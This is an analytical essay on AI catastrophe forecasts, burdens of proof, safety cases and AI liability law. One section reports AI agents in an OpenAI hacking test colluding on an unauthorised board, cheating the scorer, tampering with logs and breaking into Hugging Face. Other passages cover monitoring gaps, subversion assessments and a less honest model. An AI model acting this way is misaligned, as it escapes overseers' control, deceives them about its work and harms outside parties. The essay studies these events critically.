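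The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, including a collapse in population or in people's well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about how fast the world can change. A sceptic who thinks large changes usually take centuries will find a catastrophe by 2100 very improbable, even after one alarming test result.

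The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so their numbers don't show what forecasters in general believe. The study also doesn't show which group was right. It suggests that a failure to listen doesn't fully explain the failure to persuade. In Hahn and Oaksford's terms, the two groups had different priors, and nobody expected to find evidence strong enough to bring their views together before 2030.

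Later surveys show some movement in views on when AGI will arrive. In the institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AGI in 2047 if it arrived this century, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. We can't infer from these findings whether the sceptics of 2023 have become more worried about extinction.

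### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI's offices. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

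The test was a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in the message board activity. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any exercise, and then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. They also tried to tamper with logs. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) adds that the break-in was an attempt to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran.

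Carlsmith had written years earlier that attempts to break out of containment, get unauthorised access or manipulate rewards would be "warning shots" and should make people very worried. That nearly describes what happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the attack as an example of a pattern its researchers had warned about. A prediction is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards, though a fair count would also include failed predictions.

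Others think the attack is stronger evidence about OpenAI than about AI. In an interview that the AI Now Institute presents as *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, the former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf says that basic engineering practices would have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomous machines lets the company avoid responsibility. An article in Lawfare makes the related point that warnings about a product's frightening power can also advertise it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident," meaning one that is almost unavoidable in a complicated, closely connected system.

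Khlaaf may be right about how the agents got out, but poor security doesn't explain why they tried to cheat once they could. The prospect of free advertising doesn't make the events less real, either. But OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, so they were supposed to hack. Although they went far beyond the permitted targets, we can't assume that an agent booking flights would behave the same way.

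The attack is most relevant to Carlsmith's third premise, that it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power against people's wishes, and much less relevant to the fifth, that such systems could permanently disempower humanity. The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face to get a better score, which is very different from wanting to rule the world. A pessimist would answer that the argument never required an AI system to want power for its own sake, only that power, or someone else's computers, would be useful for whatever the system was trying to do.

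The evidence about oversight is mixed. MINT Research reports that automated monitors of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but the monitors weren't running. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 471* (2026) that the agents' communication and selflessness made him much more worried about humans losing a conflict with machines. If agents help each other in this way, using some AI systems to watch others becomes less reliable, because both might fail together.

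How much the attack should change someone's forecast depends on how surprising it was on each view. Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic agree that something like it had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the worried forecaster should raise their probability of catastrophe from 20% to 43%, and the sceptic from 0.12% to about 0.36%. Both have tripled their odds, but the sceptic still thinks catastrophe very unlikely. If the sceptic had confidently predicted that nothing like this would happen, the ratio would be larger, and the sceptic should change their forecast more.

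The attack also doesn't settle the forecasters' crux about copying and shutdown. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's systems. They reached the internet, but the models kept running on the company's own computers, where staff could turn them off. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

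The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions METR thinks investigators of such incidents should answer, including whether the agents deliberately deceived people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had taught them to behave this way. The last question could matter a great deal for estimating the risk. If developers can trace the cheating to a few badly designed exercises and remove it by fixing them, the problem may be easier than Carlsmith feared. But if the cheating comes back after the fix in a form that is harder to spot, the sceptics' position will be weaker.

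## Who should have to show that an advanced AI system is safe or dangerous?

The 22 forecasters could finish their eight weeks without agreeing, because nobody was waiting for a decision. A licensing board that has to rule on A's system can't leave the question open without favoring B, because the system stays off the market until the board rules. If there is no board, the company can release the system whenever it likes, as A wanted. People who argue about AI policy often disagree mainly about which side should prevail while the evidence is unclear.

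### Two presumptions

Most people accept that anyone who exposes others to danger must justify doing so, and that anyone who restricts other people's freedom must justify the restriction. John Stuart Mill stated the second presumption in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), writing that the burden of proof is supposed to lie with "those who are against liberty". But he also thought that society could restrict people's freedom to stop them from harming others. The two presumptions conflict when nobody knows whether an activity is harmful.

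US law assigns the burden of proof differently for medicines and dietary supplements. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first show the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective. A company that wants to sell a supplement usually doesn't have to show anything first, and the agency must prove that the supplement is unsafe to take it off the market. An herb that nobody has studied therefore can't be sold as a medicine but can usually be sold as a supplement.

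The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, drew more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, by the Center for AI Safety's count. It would treat superintelligence like a new medicine, banning its development until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition is about consent rather than proof. Even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe, the signatories would still want the public to agree to it, much as a surgeon needs a patient's consent to an operation that is almost certain to succeed.

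The first condition may be very hard to meet. If experts stay as divided as the 22 forecasters, the ban will continue even if superintelligence would be safe. The signatories presumably accept this because they think allowing unsafe superintelligence could be much worse. They ask for a ban only on superintelligence, so someone could sign the statement and still think companies should be free to release ordinary chatbots.

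Narayanan and Kapoor start from the presumption in favour of freedom. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did. They oppose policies that would restrict powerful models to a few companies, because they think this would concentrate power and leave everyone more exposed if one of those companies failed. They would rather make society more resilient, and support measures such as protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. They have also argued that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count predictions of AI catastrophe among those beliefs.

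That principle is less favourable to developers than it sounds. The belief that an advanced system is safe is also controversial, and if a company acts on it, people who reject it bear the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a state can send people to prison, whereas a company only offers a product. That difference matters a great deal when people can decline the product, but less when the product can break into the computers of people who never bought it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

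President Donald Trump's administration also puts the burden on those who want restrictions. An executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy and a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the ground that American companies were racing foreign rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have since called for AI development to slow down. The administration and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, oppose a slowdown, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

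### The case for asking developers

Developers have most of the evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI companies reveal so little about their safety measures and tests that outsiders struggle to verify the companies' claims or to work out who is liable when something goes wrong. As with tax returns, it makes sense to ask the party that keeps the records to produce them. This is a reason for developers to disclose what they know, but it doesn't settle what should happen if they disclose everything and the evidence is still unclear.

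Developers also choose the risk and collect much of the profit, while other people may suffer most of the harm. Suppose that releasing a system would earn a company $1 billion, benefit nobody else, and have a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society. But if the company is worth $20 billion, its own expected loss is only $400 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. The release is therefore a good bet for its shareholders, and the company has a reason to find weak evidence of safety convincing.

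The same problem arises during training, before there is anything to sell. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who thought OpenAI was treating its training as something that must go ahead, with a promise to keep incidents to a minimum. Heelan would instead start from the rule that a company must not interfere with other people's systems, and may train its models only if it can guarantee that it won't. He thinks any difficulty in giving that guarantee is the company's problem.

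Mowshowitz is more lenient and would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so. In the example above, the company would have to insure itself for the full $100 billion, which would give its shareholders the same reason to be careful as everyone else. He thinks unlimited damage should be treated differently.

A company can compensate people whose files it has destroyed, but if a disaster killed everyone, there would be nobody left to sue or to pay. If we wait for proof that a system is dangerous, it might come too late. This is the best reason to ask developers for some evidence of safety in advance, but it applies only to systems that could plausibly do harm on that scale, not to a spelling checker.

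### Three objections

The first objection is that nobody can prove an AI system safe. Anthropic accepted in 2024 that guaranteeing safety was probably infeasible. But regulators don't require aircraft makers to guarantee safety either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why a system is "safe enough", meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. People will disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and as with the handyman's ladder, the answer depends on what they stand to lose by waiting. Demanding absolute proof amounts to demanding a permanent ban, so anyone who does so should argue for that ban.

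Delaying a new AI system can do harm. OpenAI argues in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, that AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases and defend against cyberattacks. If a new system would do these things better, some people will be worse off for each month it stays in the laboratory. Precautions also cost money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. These drawbacks are a stronger argument against an indefinite ban than against a two-week pause, and stronger still if no existing system can do the same work.

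Developers also say that their rivals will carry on regardless. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system a month later, one company's pause has only delayed the danger by a month. But because every company can say this about the others, the argument supports a rule that binds all of them better than it supports having no rule, although a national rule would still leave out companies abroad.

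### Arguing about priors instead

The software developer Yonatan Cale thinks people should stop talking about burdens of proof in disputes like this one. He objects that people who use the phrase are telling one side of a conversation that it doesn't have to do anything. He recommends saying "My prior is this, and here's why."

Cale's main example is vaccination. Someone might say that vaccine supporters have the burden of proof because putting something in your body is unusual. This assumes we should judge vaccines as one of the many things people might put in their bodies. If the speaker stated this as a prior, a listener could suggest a better comparison, such as the record of earlier vaccines. For a proposed pause in AI development, Cale asks whether we should start from how we treat new technologies in general, how we would treat an approaching meteor, or what most experts recommend.

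This would improve many arguments. A and B might find that A was thinking of past software releases and B of past encounters between a stronger species and a weaker one. They could then discuss which comparison fits the system better, instead of telling each other to prove it.

Some of Cale's priors are not probabilities, however. One he likes, that governments should not force people to do things, is a view about what governments may do, so a study of side effects would not change it much. Even people who agree on every probability may disagree about policy, because they disagree about how bad a delay would be. And after everyone has stated their priors, the board may still be evenly split and, like the judge in the Schaffer case, need a rule about who should lose.

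### How a safety case divides the work

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI companies did. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, British law required the operators of such platforms to submit safety cases to a regulator.

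The developer begins with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, such as "This system will not sabotage our research while our staff are using it." The developer then divides it into smaller, testable claims, supplies evidence for each, and explains why these claims, if true, would establish the main one. A reviewer looks for claims that the evidence doesn't support and for dangers that the argument leaves out.

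In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Apollo Research, is to assess whether OpenAI's models could engage in subversion, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
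- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second claim is weak by itself, because a model that recognised a test might behave well only until the test was over. The fourth would fill this gap, since monitors could catch the model planning this. But if the fourth claim is false, the second and third lose much of their support, because nobody could be sure they would have noticed an attempt. This danger is real, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax.

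Setting out the argument like this also helps critics. B can say which of the four claims is false, or what danger they all miss, instead of having to dispute the general statement that the system is safe. If B can't do either, A can fairly ask what more B wants.

The reviewer's independence matters as much as the argument. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

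A poorly reviewed safety case can do more harm than having none, because once it is finished, people have a reason to stop looking for dangers. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people involved had largely assumed that the type of plane was safe because it had a long record of successful flights, and the firm that was supposed to check the work independently had not done so properly.

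### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Safety cases usually concern a system that is about to go into use, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before any release. OpenAI has since proposed extending them to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from the scores it receives. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complications that make AI harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear reactors.

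*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes how the process is supposed to work. The documents must cover how the training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is sound. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on that case. A run also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

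Any of the leaders can refuse, so the training team has to persuade all of them, and one leader's doubt can be enough to stop a run. The dissenting report is a good addition because it makes finding faults somebody's job. People who build a system may not look very hard for reasons to abandon it, and Haddon-Cave's review suggests that others may not either unless someone tells them to.

But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and answers to its management. The auditors can find that a safety case is bad, but they can't stop the run. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He thinks the whole list is well ahead of current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

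According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or its release. OpenAI has since described checks on those stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

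### When tests are inconclusive

A company also has to decide what to do when its tests give no clear answer. Suppose a test measures whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Models that score below 20 almost certainly couldn't, and models that score above 80 almost certainly could. A new model scores 50. If the company's rules require strict safeguards only when tests show danger, it doesn't have to add them. If the rules require strict safeguards unless tests rule danger out, it has to add them.

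The choice between these rules also affects how well companies test. A careless test is more likely to leave the answer unclear. Under the first rule, a company with an unclear result doesn't have to add safeguards. Under the second, it does, which gives it a reason to design a better test.

Anthropic followed the second rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls ASL-3 protections. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had with earlier models, that the model could substantially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. The protections included filters for dangerous requests about such weapons and stronger security against theft of the model.

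OpenAI reasoned similarly on 7 August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had a "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. It then required its strictest security for any work involving Astra, and many tasks remained on hold until staff could move them to safer systems. Help Net Security reports that the company had also paused some training for two weeks and was delaying its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

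On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. If its rules had required proof of danger, it could have kept using weaker controls for another 25 days. On 3 September it began releasing the model to selected customers, with limits on its most powerful cyber tools. At both companies, doubt led to precautions rather than a ban. Precautions are easier to justify on weak evidence because they are less restrictive.

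"Cannot rule out" still needs a standard of proof, since nobody can rule anything out completely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A 5% chance that a model could cause harm on that scale would justify added precautions, but a one-in-a-trillion chance would not. A company that doesn't say roughly how likely the harm must be to justify precautions can apply a stricter standard to one model than to the next.

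Tests can also give clear but wrong answers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that misbehaved in ways its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused its employees' access, used the failures to write new tests, and later restored limited access. OpenAI sees this as support for releasing models in stages and learning from what goes wrong. The episode is equally a warning that passing the known tests may not rule out danger. Releasing in stages is sensible if the early stages are small enough that a failure would do little harm, and the developer has to show that they are.

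Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did find a problem. OpenAI's head of safety systems told *The Wall Street Journal*, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. The company cancelled the release. Under either kind of rule, evidence like this should be enough to justify extra precautions.

### What happens when a company can't show safety

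A threshold is useful only if something happens when a company crosses it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the company policies it examined set out conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but since rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it no longer promises to do so unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped and less careful ones continued.

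That reasoning may be correct, but it changes what the burden of proof means. A company that is level with its rivals would not lose by default if it failed to show that its next system is safe. It could still go ahead, though it would have to explain itself in public, which has some value.

Developers have since looked for ways to pause without falling behind. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared standards under which a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set level of capability. This would put the burden on developers and partly answer the objection about rivals. InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play. A few hours before OpenAI's proposal, Amodei had presented proposals for legislation on the pace of AI development. Anthropic has also delayed preparatory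 training of new models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident.

OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Unless that changes, a developer would decide when its own burden of proof begins.

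### What the law requires people to show

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs claims for damage caused by defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. It then adds several presumptions in their favor, which the company may rebut.

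| If | The court presumes that |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has to | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
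| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The product was defective, the defect caused the damage, or both |

Suppose an AI system controls a patient's insulin pump, and she collapses after an overdose. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the company to hand over its records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the system was defective. If the company complies but nobody can trace how the system arrived at the dose, she can still win by showing that a defect probably caused the overdose. The company could reply by proving that another firm's sensor had sent the wrong reading.

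The directive's justification, as quoted in The National Law Review, is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person". How much the last presumption helps will depend on the country. Where civil courts already require only that a claim be more likely than not, proving that a defect is "likely" may be little easier than proving the defect. The presumption should help more in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced.

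A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This may become an important defence for AI developers, who often can't explain what their systems do. But the directive refers to the objective state of knowledge, so a developer can't escape liability just by showing that its own engineers didn't know about the defect.

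The directive is of limited use against the largest dangers. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury and some kinds of damage to property and data, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover its losses. It also applies only after harm has occurred, so it can make developers more careful but doesn't require them to show anything before a release.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases where the claimant must prove fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. The claimant would have had to show that the company was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the AI system's behaviour, and that this behaviour had caused the damage. The court could then have presumed the link between the fault and the behaviour, which is often the hardest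 part to prove because it lies inside the system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving such cases to national law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe before anything has gone wrong, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. Developers will therefore have to disclose their precautions, but they won't have to persuade an official that those precautions are good enough. If the state thinks a developer has broken the law, it will have to prove that in court.

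Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, so someone other than the developers would also check their work. How much this adds depends on what the auditors have to establish. Showing that a company followed its safety plan is much easier than showing that the plan would prevent a disaster. If auditors only have to show the first, a company with a weak plan could pass every year.

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had safeguards that a third party had approved. American courts normally place the burden of proof on whoever seeks such an order, and Uthmeier tried to meet it with the company's own statements. In the motion, which thezvi quotes, he says that OpenAI concedes that its service threatens human survival and has asked the government to restrain it. Weeks earlier, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy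 window is open. We need to act*, had indeed called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules. But a company can want rules for the whole industry without admitting that its present product is too dangerous to sell. The court could accept every quotation in the motion and still find that the state had given evidence about future systems rather than ChatGPT.
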